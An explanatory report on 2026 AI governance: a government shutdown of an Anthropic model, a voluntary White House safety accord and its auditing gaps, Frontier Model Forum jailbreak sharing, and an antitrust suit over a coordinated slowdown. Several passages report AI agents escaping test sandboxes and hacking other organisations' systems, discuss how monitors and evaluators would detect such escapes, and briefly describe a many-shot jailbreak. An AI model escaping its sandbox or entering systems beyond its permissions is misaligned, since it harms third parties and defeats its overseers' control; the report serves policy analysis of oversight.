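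The threat of a shutdown might be useful if it made companies more willing to test their models properly. In the earlier example of companies A and B, inspection worked because only the company that broke its promise paid a fine. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK institute and private experts, but still lost access to the market. If a careful company and a careless one face the same risk of a shutdown, the threat gives neither a reason to be careful. It may even encourage companies to do whatever pleases officials, which might not improve safety.

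### What the companies gained and lost

The shutdown came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Its customers learned that a government order could, without warning, cut off a product they relied on. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that only legislation can give companies lasting protection from such orders.

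Anthropic also had more obligations after the dispute than before. It promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and to provide staff to work with the testers. It offered a large amount of computing power for government testing and research, and said it would quickly report serious ways around its safeguards. These commitments could make testing much better because they would give government testers most of what they lack. Anthropic presented them partly as a continuation of earlier work, but it made them on the day the government lifted the controls, so it is hard to say how voluntary they were.

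In return, the leading companies gained influence. They commented on rules that smaller rivals have not been able to read, and they will help choose which organisations get the most powerful models first. Just Security argues that large companies may prefer this kind of informal bargaining to a comprehensive law, as long as they trust their access to the White House. June's events suggest that such access is unreliable, since Anthropic had spent weeks helping the administration develop its approach to the order when the controls arrived.

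Foreign governments also have a stake in who counts as a trusted partner. The European Commission reached an agreement on access to Mythos in June. Before that, Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed American permission to share the model, according to people who spoke to CNBC. The long delay may therefore have had less to do with Anthropic's reluctance than it seemed.

The summer's events may make CAISI's work harder, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls. LawAI had warned of a similar conflict in the planned German institute. The action against Anthropic followed a report from Amazon, and no public evidence suggests that CAISI's findings were used against the company. But a developer deciding how much to show CAISI now has to consider what the rest of the department might do with the results.

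## The White House accord of September 2026

By September 2026 the Trump administration had shown that it could take a model off the market, but it had published no rules on how a company should make its models safe. On 29 September it accepted rules that AI companies had largely written themselves. Six of them signed a one-page accord promising to set up safety controls, check that they work, hire an outside auditor and have a committee of directors supervise the results. The accord has no legal force and names no penalty for breaking it, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

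### Who signed and who didn't

Trump posted the accord online as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but it is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces most of the text. "Super intelligence" here means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Trump prefers the term, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

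Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Because xAI is now part of SpaceX, later reports list SpaceX as the signatory.

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), drawing on reporting by Semafor and Politico, reports that Zuckerberg came up with the idea and drafted the text. The idea grew out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives ahead of a White House lunch. Huang gathered support for it and, along with administration officials, reportedly helped shape the wording. The head of one of the signatories thus wrote the first draft, whereas independent chairs decided on the text of the EU's Code of Practice after hearing from the companies.

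Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments, which xAI had not. Microsoft's absence from the accord is awkward because, as AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) points out, the company is developing its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the summer before the accord, several signatories admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Eight days before the lunch, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada but not the United States, called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models.

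### The four layers

The text has fewer than 400 words, and most of it describes four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promises to set up.

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) during training and deployment. The text gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to watch. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
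2. **An internal team.** A separate group inside the company checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that staff fix any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider makes its own assessment of the same things.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

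The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve.

The first layer covers training, which existing laws handle badly. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that escapes from a test, and California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report its July attack on Hugging Face. A company that follows the accord has to guard against such escapes whether or not a law covers them.

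The fourth layer addresses a failure that became public on the day of the signing. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives will find it harder to suppress a warning if directors hear from the internal team directly. This safeguard depends on the directors' independence, which the accord does not define. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect the board.

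Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies already did some of what they agreed to in the accord in some form, or had promised to. OpenAI, for instance, already had a board committee that could review release decisions.

### The model in financial control

Large companies have long controlled their finances in much the same way. For example, a company might have a control that requires two managers to approve every payment above $10,000. Internal auditors, who do not make payments, check a sample for both approvals. An outside accounting firm does its own tests and gives an opinion. An audit committee of independent directors hears from both groups and can meet them without the chief executive present.

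The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made much of this compulsory for companies listed in America, after accounting frauds destroyed the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the company's accounts while earning slightly more from consulting for it than from auditing it. The Act restricted such consulting and gave the audit committee, instead of the executives, the job of hiring and paying the auditor.

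The accord copies the structure of financial auditing but omits the parts that make it enforceable. Financial auditors work to detailed accounting standards, and a public board inspects their work and can bar them from practising. Investors can read the auditor's opinion. A company's chief executive and finance chief personally certify the accounts, and can go to prison if they knowingly certify false ones. Under the accord, AI companies have no shared standards yet, their auditors need no licence, and their executives don't have to sign anything except the accord itself.

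Accounting also had a common unit long before anyone required audits. Two competent accountants who examine the same payments should reach nearly the same total in dollars, while equally competent AI specialists can disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. Trump put a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of supervising it. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would head the force. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that in October the force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

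On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. The table shows them next to the matching parts of financial control, following the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | Counterpart in finance | Agreed date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Rules such as two approvals for a payment | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
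| Internal team | Internal audit | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Outside accounting firm | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Audit committee | First review by 31 January 2027 |

The companies committed less firmly to the last date than to the others. They agreed to form the team and hire the auditor, but only "will aim to" have the board committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

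The deadlines also require a company to hire its auditor a month before the committee that should supervise the auditor has to hold its first review. Executives can therefore choose who checks their work, which Sarbanes-Oxley was written to prevent. The company must also hire the auditor before the minimum standards are due. The auditor could usefully comment on the standards, but it would then be checking compliance with rules it had helped to write.

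The December statement left the most important terms open. The controls must monitor "critical areas", which nobody has fully defined. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the year-end roadmaps are to cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, with no mention of the chemical threats named in September. There is no deadline for finishing an audit or for having the safeguards fully in place. A company could therefore meet every deadline by the end of January without any outsider having examined a training run.

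In September the companies promised that their models would not enter systems in "unintended" ways, but the December statement uses "unexpected" instead. The change is probably just loose drafting, but it could matter in a dispute. After the escapes of 2026, a developer can hardly call another one unexpected, so on a literal reading the promise would no longer cover it.

### What an AI safety audit would examine

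An AI safety audit checks whether a company's safety controls exist and work. For example, a company might require every agent in training to run in a sealed environment with no route to the internet, while a second program watches it and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. An auditor would read the rule, then examine the records from a sample of training runs to see whether the environment was sealed and the monitor switched on each time, how long staff took to read any alerts, and what they did in response.

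An evaluator examines the model instead. Under the same rule, the evaluator would put the agent in the sealed environment and test whether it could escape and whether the monitor would catch it.

Audits and evaluations can each miss problems the other would find. In July, OpenAI's models got out of their test through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. An auditor with a checklist might have passed that environment as sealed, while an evaluator who gave a capable model a few days to break out might have discovered the flaw. But an evaluator would probably not notice that staff had ignored the previous month's alerts. Evaluation results also go out of date when the company trains a new model, whereas an audit of procedures can stay useful longer.

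The accord lets companies choose an "auditor or evaluator". Either one would assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If its rule requires staff to read alerts within a month, and they do, the control is operating as intended. Stelling and colleagues had marked down Anthropic's yearly review for much the same weakness. A good audit would also need to assess whether the controls are adequate, which the accord does not clearly require.

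Checking samples, as accountants do, may also work badly for AI audits. Suppose 1% of a company's training runs have an open internet connection by mistake. An auditor who examines 300 runs at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. If the fault affects one run in 10,000, the same sample has only a 3% chance of catching it, and the auditor would need about 30,000 runs to reach 95%. Accountants can tolerate missing an error that rare because it seldom changes the total, but a single escaped AI agent can be enough to cause harm, and OpenAI's own search for incidents covered billions of runs. Auditors will therefore need software that searches all the records, and probably an AI model to run the search, in which case they will have to decide whose model to use.

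### Who could do it, and who pays

Large accounting firms know how to test controls and write reports that lawyers can rely on, but few of their staff have trained a frontier model. Specialist evaluators such as METR know the models much better, but they are small, and several have worked closely with the companies they would audit. Cybersecurity firms fall in between, since they already test networks for intrusion and could learn to test whether an AI agent can escape from one. Government institutes have some of the right skills, but an audit by one would hardly count as self-regulation.

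Six companies agreed to find auditors within four weeks, and the accord sets no qualifications for those auditors. Demand for auditors will grow because Illinois law also requires yearly audits of large developers from 2028. A shortage would give companies an excuse to appoint someone they already know. It could also create conflicts of interest like the one at SaferAI, which graded a safety framework it had helped to write.

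The accord doesn't address payment either, so the companies will presumably pay, as they do for financial audits. That can corrupt the results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

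AI companies could adopt most of that arrangement without a new law. The six companies could pay into a common fund, let someone else assign the auditors, and have a second auditor repeat some of the checks. Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified auditors, and companies would worry about an auditor carrying secrets between rivals. But a common fund and repeat checks would avoid both problems.

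### One imagined finding

A hypothetical case shows how much the accord leaves to each company. An auditor samples 300 training runs and finds that three had an open internet connection, which the company's rules forbid. In one of them, an agent had logged in to another business's server and copied some files.

| Stage | What the accord requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | An independent assessment | Whether the auditor sees the raw logs or a selection |
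| Judging how serious it is | Nothing | Any scale of severity |
| Telling the directors | A report to the board committee | How soon |
| Warning the other business | Nothing | Who does it, and when |
| Fixing the fault | A fix, which the committee must ensure | A deadline, and whether training stops meanwhile |
| Confirming the fix | Nothing specific | Whether the auditor tests again |
| Telling the public | Nothing | Whether anyone publishes the finding |

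The accord sets no deadline for a fix, so a fault could affect many more training runs before the company corrects it. If the company starts 1,000 runs a day and 1% of them have the same fault, a month's delay means about 300 more runs with a route to the internet. Pausing training would prevent this, but the company would fall a month behind its rivals, and the accord leaves that choice to the directors.

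The business whose server the agent entered may never hear about it. The government might, because the task force told companies in October to report incidents, but the accord itself doesn't require them to. State and European reporting rules might not cover the case either.

Management might also dispute the finding. A listed company that dismisses its financial auditor has to announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreement over the accounts. Under the accord, an AI company could replace an auditor it considered too strict without announcing the change, and the public would not know that the first auditor had found anything.

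### What supporters and critics think

Supporters see the accord as a quick way to reach an agreement that everyone can build on. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" that still leaves questions unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord aims to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. The investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, compared the meeting to Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference that designed the post-war monetary system.

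The comparison to Bretton Woods is generous, since forty-four countries attended that conference and it led to permanent institutions with money and staff. Zuckerberg and Amodei, who signed the accord, were more restrained. Both called it "a start", and Amodei added that how to deal with AI's risks was "still under discussion".

Under the accord, each company assesses its own work, then hires someone to check the assessment. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", but that would be a stronger arrangement. In the American nuclear industry, engineers from rival utilities inspect each other's plants, and they know where to look.

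Speaking to AFP, the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that broke its commitments, and argued that an audit, the accord's strongest measure, would not stop models from hacking. The chemical industry's experience supports him, since accidents did not measurably fall after its Responsible Care program added outside certification in 2005. But Barbry also thinks companies cannot simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation are growing.

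Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, wants legal liability and regulation because, he argues, the public suffers the consequences of the companies' race. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, also doubts that self-policing deserves so much trust, and expects hacking incidents to have greater consequences as models improve. Their objection is hard to answer from the accord's text alone, because a company that promises to install controls still gains by skipping them unless someone penalizes it.

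Companies sometimes keep promises to avoid a stricter law, but the administration has weakened that incentive. Although the accord mentions that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps", on the day Trump signed it, he promised never to stifle AI's growth. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads the accord as a sign that the United States will stick with self-regulation.

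### Investors and customers

Investors could enforce the pledge if a safety failure cost them money. Anthropic warns investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports. These warnings had evidently not deterred many investors, since Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of more than $2 trillion and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

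A warning in a prospectus mostly protects the company, because investors who knew about a risk can't easily claim that the company deceived them. But investors could sue over their losses if a company falsely told them that an independent auditor had approved its controls. American courts have also allowed investors to sue companies that described a risk as merely possible after it had already happened. These lawsuits compensate shareholders for a fall in the share price, so a hospital whose records an AI agent destroyed would get nothing from them.

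Business customers have more direct power, because they can refuse to buy. Many already ask cloud providers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant describes and tests the provider's security controls. They could ask AI companies for a similar report on the accord's first layer, and a bank choosing between two equally good models might well prefer the one whose developer had such a report. However, customers mainly want protection for themselves. Hugging Face was the target of a test at OpenAI, and being a target didn't give it a contract with OpenAI that it could cancel.

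### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against a broken promise even where no AI law exists. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

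This can turn a voluntary pledge into an enforceable one. American companies could choose whether to join Privacy Shield, a programme for transferring personal data from Europe, but the FTC took action against dozens that falsely claimed to belong to it or to its predecessor. By the same reasoning, the FTC could easily take action against an AI company that advertised independent audits without having any.

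The FTC would find it harder to bring a case based on the accord itself. Most people who use a chatbot have never read the accord, so the FTC would struggle to show that it influenced their choice. Phrases such as "robust internal controls" are too vague to be clearly false, and a company that only promised to "aim to" hold a meeting has not lied if the meeting never happens. The FTC's chances will improve if companies start quoting the accord in their marketing or falsely announce that they have met its deadlines.

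The penalty for a first offence is also weak, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for an initial deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order that sets rules for the company's conduct, often for 20 years, and can seek large fines if the company breaks them. Facebook, now Meta, accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

The 2019 settlement required Facebook to run a privacy programme with staff responsible for compliance, bring in an outside assessor and create an independent privacy committee on its board. These requirements are close to the four layers of the accord that Zuckerberg drafted seven years later. Meta therefore already has experience of a binding version, but the accord leaves out the parts that made the settlement binding. Under the settlement, the FTC can approve or remove Facebook's assessor, who may not rely mainly on management's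 word. Zuckerberg must also personally certify compliance and can face penalties for a false certificate.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting. Companies may take the deadlines more seriously because he can subpoena them. But if a company missed a deadline or described an audit inaccurately, Ferguson would have to decide whether to bring a case over an accord that his own task force supervises and that the president has praised as "tremendous self-policing".

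## Sharing safety information between competitors

The companies that signed the September accord agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards. Four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) already exchanged information about dangerous flaws through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also includes Amazon and Microsoft. American law generally lets competitors warn each other about such flaws, but agreeing to slow down carries much greater legal risk. In September 2026 four subscribers sued AI companies, alleging that they had made such an agreement.

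### Why a rival's discovery matters

A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models, because developers train them in similar ways. In 2024 Anthropic published a jailbreak that fills a prompt with a long series of invented conversations in which an AI answers dangerous questions, and ends with the attacker's real question. It worked on models from OpenAI and Meta as well as Anthropic's own. Attackers can also move between companies, so a group of hackers banned by OpenAI can try Google the same day.

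Companies still have reasons not to share safety information. A company that reports a flaw admits a weakness that customers, regulators or courts might hold against it. If it describes a dangerous ability, it may reveal how good an unreleased model is. The more people know about an unfixed flaw, the more likely an attacker is to learn of it.

Each company can also benefit from the others' openness without contributing anything. Suppose six companies each find ten different jailbreaks a month. If they share everything, each can block 60. A company that keeps its own ten secret still hears about the other 50, so it can also block 60, while its rivals can block only 50. If all six keep their findings secret for this reason, each can block only ten.

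### What the Forum is

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month they promised the White House they would set up or join a body for developing safety standards. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit that is funded by its members' fees, is overseen by a board of their representatives and does not lobby.

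The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $2 million for FY 2024 and $3 million for FY 2025.

The Forum publishes technical reports on how to assess dangerous abilities, set thresholds, design safeguards and use outside assessors. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors set up. The fund helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions to measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Safety teams and regulators outside the Forum can also use the test.

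### How a warning passes between members

At first the Forum mostly alerted researchers at member companies to findings that another member was publishing, such as Anthropic's on jailbreaks and OpenAI's on malicious users. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share more. The agreement covers only three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

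| Kind of information | Examples | What the sender may reveal about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | Jailbreaks, or corrupted training data | How to get past its safeguards |
| Threats | Who is attacking a model, and how | That it has been a target |
| Dangerous abilities | Help with weapons, hacking, or acting without human control | What its newest models can do |

If a researcher at a Frontier Model Forum member company finds a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, the company may share it because the flaw bears on a severe risk. Sharing is voluntary. Any warning goes through the Forum's confidential channel to the people who build safeguards at the other member companies. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which recipients may use the information, including testing their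 own models, improving filters and creating training examples that teach a model to refuse. None of the nine covers advertising that a rival's model is less safe.

The agreement's three categories do not cover ordinary fraud, discrimination, prices or release dates. Companies outside the Forum, such as xAI and Mistral, do not receive the warnings, though the Forum planned in February 2026 to try sharing with some non-members. Governments do not automatically receive them either. The Forum is still exploring how to share with governments, although many developers have their own voluntary channels to CAISI.

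The Forum also argues that sharing a flaw with other members should not trigger a legal duty to report it, because companies would share less if it did. They probably would, but without that duty, six companies could know about a serious weakness in frontier models while the regulators responsible for those models did not.

Outsiders can see very little of this sharing. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public updates, the latest from May 2026, before that summer's break-ins by AI agents. None includes the text of the agreement or gives the number of warnings. They also leave out how quickly a member must report a flaw, whether all members receive every warning, and whether anyone checks that members act on the warnings.

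### Whether sharing has changed any safeguards

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate science or an attack. Three months later, the Forum claimed that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

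No company is publicly known to have changed a particular safeguard because of a warning it received through the agreement. Companies may well have done so, since they have strong reason to block a jailbreak that works, and they may have kept the details private to avoid helping attackers. But the Forum could publish how many warnings were sent, what share led to a fix, and how long fixes typically took, without describing any of the flaws.

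Wang and colleagues gave companies marks for joining the Forum, but these marks do not measure how much safety information the companies shared.

The best-known case of cooperation protects the companies' own business as well as the public. In April 2026, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary that cites Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. A developer that does this without permission can copy the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards, which is a safety problem. It is also a commercial problem, because the copy competes with the original.

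### Why a warning and a delay differ in law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of the justification.

Two companies that agree to share information about a security flaw can still each choose what to release, when, and at what price, and their customers get safer products. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But if the two companies agree to delay their next models by three months, customers have to wait, and neither company can win them over by releasing sooner.

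A concern for safety may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful should ask Congress for an exemption.

Sharing can also lead competitors to agree on delays. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of holding back pollution-control technology that they had a pact to share, by agreeing to install new devices only on a common date. The carmakers settled without admitting the accusation. An AI company that hears of a flaw from a rival may delay its own model for as long as it likes, but it takes a legal risk if it first gets the rival to promise to do the same.

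### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to coordinate to slow the progress of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide.

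According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the subscribers allege in their complaint that the executives' public replies amounted to an illegal agreement under Section 1, and that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers object only to "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself.

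The public replies, such as Musk's "Dario is right", look like weak evidence of an agreement, because four executives can share an opinion without promising each other anything. The subscribers' allegation that Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan is stronger, and the working group could matter even more, depending on what its members discussed.

The subscribers also have to prove that they lost something. They argue that they pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. Suppose this made a $20 subscription worth $1 less each month. A subscriber would lose $12 in a year, which antitrust law would triple to $36, or $36 million for every million subscribers. But the court would need to work out how good the models would otherwise have been, and the subscribers concede in their complaint that the effect on products has not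 yet appeared.

As of 3 October, none of the companies had responded in court and the judge had not certified the case as a class action. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the other companies' responses on 15 October. The first case conference is set for 23 December 2026.

### A waiver or clearer guidance

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that in his essay he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", even if it did not take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety rules but did not need an exemption or a new law to start work.

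Both may be right, but about different kinds of cooperation. Forum members have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025 without a waiver, but a joint limit on the speed of progress would be hard to defend without one.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later called the exemption request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for conversations. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks.

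Congress considered a narrower idea. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill to exempt AI companies that share information about threats (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Most safety work may not need an antitrust exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow down for safety needs special protection. One answer it offered was that no exemption is needed, because existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow cooperation. The experts also considered whether regulators should give clearer guidance. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies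 have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests. For example, a company can describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue.

Guidance is overdue. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the Justice Department and the FTC are updating guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they last issued in 2000. In June, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, asked Congress to clarify which security information companies may share, especially about distillation (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). His request is sensible, because sharing detection methods is legally safer for competitors than jointly deciding which customers to cut off.

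However, regulators can promise in guidance not to sue, but they can't stop private customers from suing, as the September lawsuit shows. An agency waiver wouldn't stop those suits either, so companies that want full protection for a joint slowdown need an act of Congress.

### Whether the Forum is a club

Industry bodies have sometimes used safety standards against competitors. In 1980 American steel companies recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic tubing for electrical wires. They won the vote 394 to 390, and a plastic tubing maker later won damages in court.

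Nobody has shown that the Forum has done anything similar, but its structure gives outsiders little protection. All six board members listed in its annual report work for member companies, most of them in policy or public affairs. The Forum's founding statement, *Our purpose*, promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the annual report does not mention one.

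The entry requirements favour large companies too. A 2024 version of Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* asks applicants to publish safety guidelines, have a review process that could delay a release, support the Forum financially for at least three years, and show that they can build or deploy frontier models at scale. The safety conditions are reasonable, since a careless member could leak a dangerous jailbreak. The financial condition is harder to justify, because it could keep a small developer from receiving a warning about biological weapons that its users need as much as a large company's users do.

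The Forum answers that it does not lobby, that it publishes much of its work and that its definition of a frontier model is deliberately broad. A model qualifies if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company can join even if it is some way behind the leaders.

These are fair points, but an organization can shape rules without lobbying. The Forum contributes to technical standards, and legislators in California and Europe have already turned companies' safety practices into law. Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific policies. He then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing information-sharing channels, one of which the Forum runs, instead of creating new ones.

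Three of the Forum's founders now want a body with more authority. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the organisation is modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that must approve most of its rules. The AI companies plan to start theirs by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

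## What AI companies ask governments to do

The standards organisation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning resembles one that Google proposed in June 2026. That summer Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each published a plan for how governments should deal with frontier AI. Microsoft's main proposal dates from 2023. The five companies disagree most about whether anyone outside a company should be able to block a model's release. Most of their answers suit their own commercial position, but they may still be good proposals.

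### Five proposals compared

The table draws on the companies' own documents and, for Microsoft and parts of OpenAI's position, on the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues.

| Company | Who would test models | Who could block a release | Who would audit | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The developer, independent evaluators and a government agency | The government | At least one independent evaluator | Test summaries, safety framework, risk reports and the evaluator's review |
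| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI | Nobody | Independent auditors | A safety framework |
| Google, June 2026 | The developer, and later independent auditors | No explicit power; the developer vouches for its own compliance | Professional audit firms, once a year | A safety framework, but no audit reports |
| Meta, August 2026 | The developer, with early government access | Meta's own board | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
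| Microsoft, 2023 | Outside testers, as part of licensing | A licensing agency | No separate audits | Annual transparency reports |

Microsoft asked for some of the strictest controls three years before the others published their plans. The agency it proposed would have licensed advanced models and the data centres where companies train them. Developers would have given notice of large training runs, and operators of critical infrastructure would have had "safety brakes" to disconnect a misbehaving AI system. Microsoft made this proposal before the EU agreed on the AI Act and before AI agents could do much, so it may want something different today.

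### Anthropic's power to block a model

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the company's framework, which would let the government block or deter the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and the automation of AI research, which could worsen the other three dangers.

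The proposed rules would apply only to models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

Each of these developers would have to engage an independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Pielemeier and colleagues find that Anthropic has the most detailed plan for keeping evaluators independent, including random assignment, which was part of the successful experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Anthropic (2026) says in the full document that it is more confident about some parts of the framework than others.

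Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its dominance. The size thresholds weaken that accusation because they exempt most start-ups. But a rival just above the thresholds would need much the same security and evaluations as Anthropic, with less revenue to pay for them.

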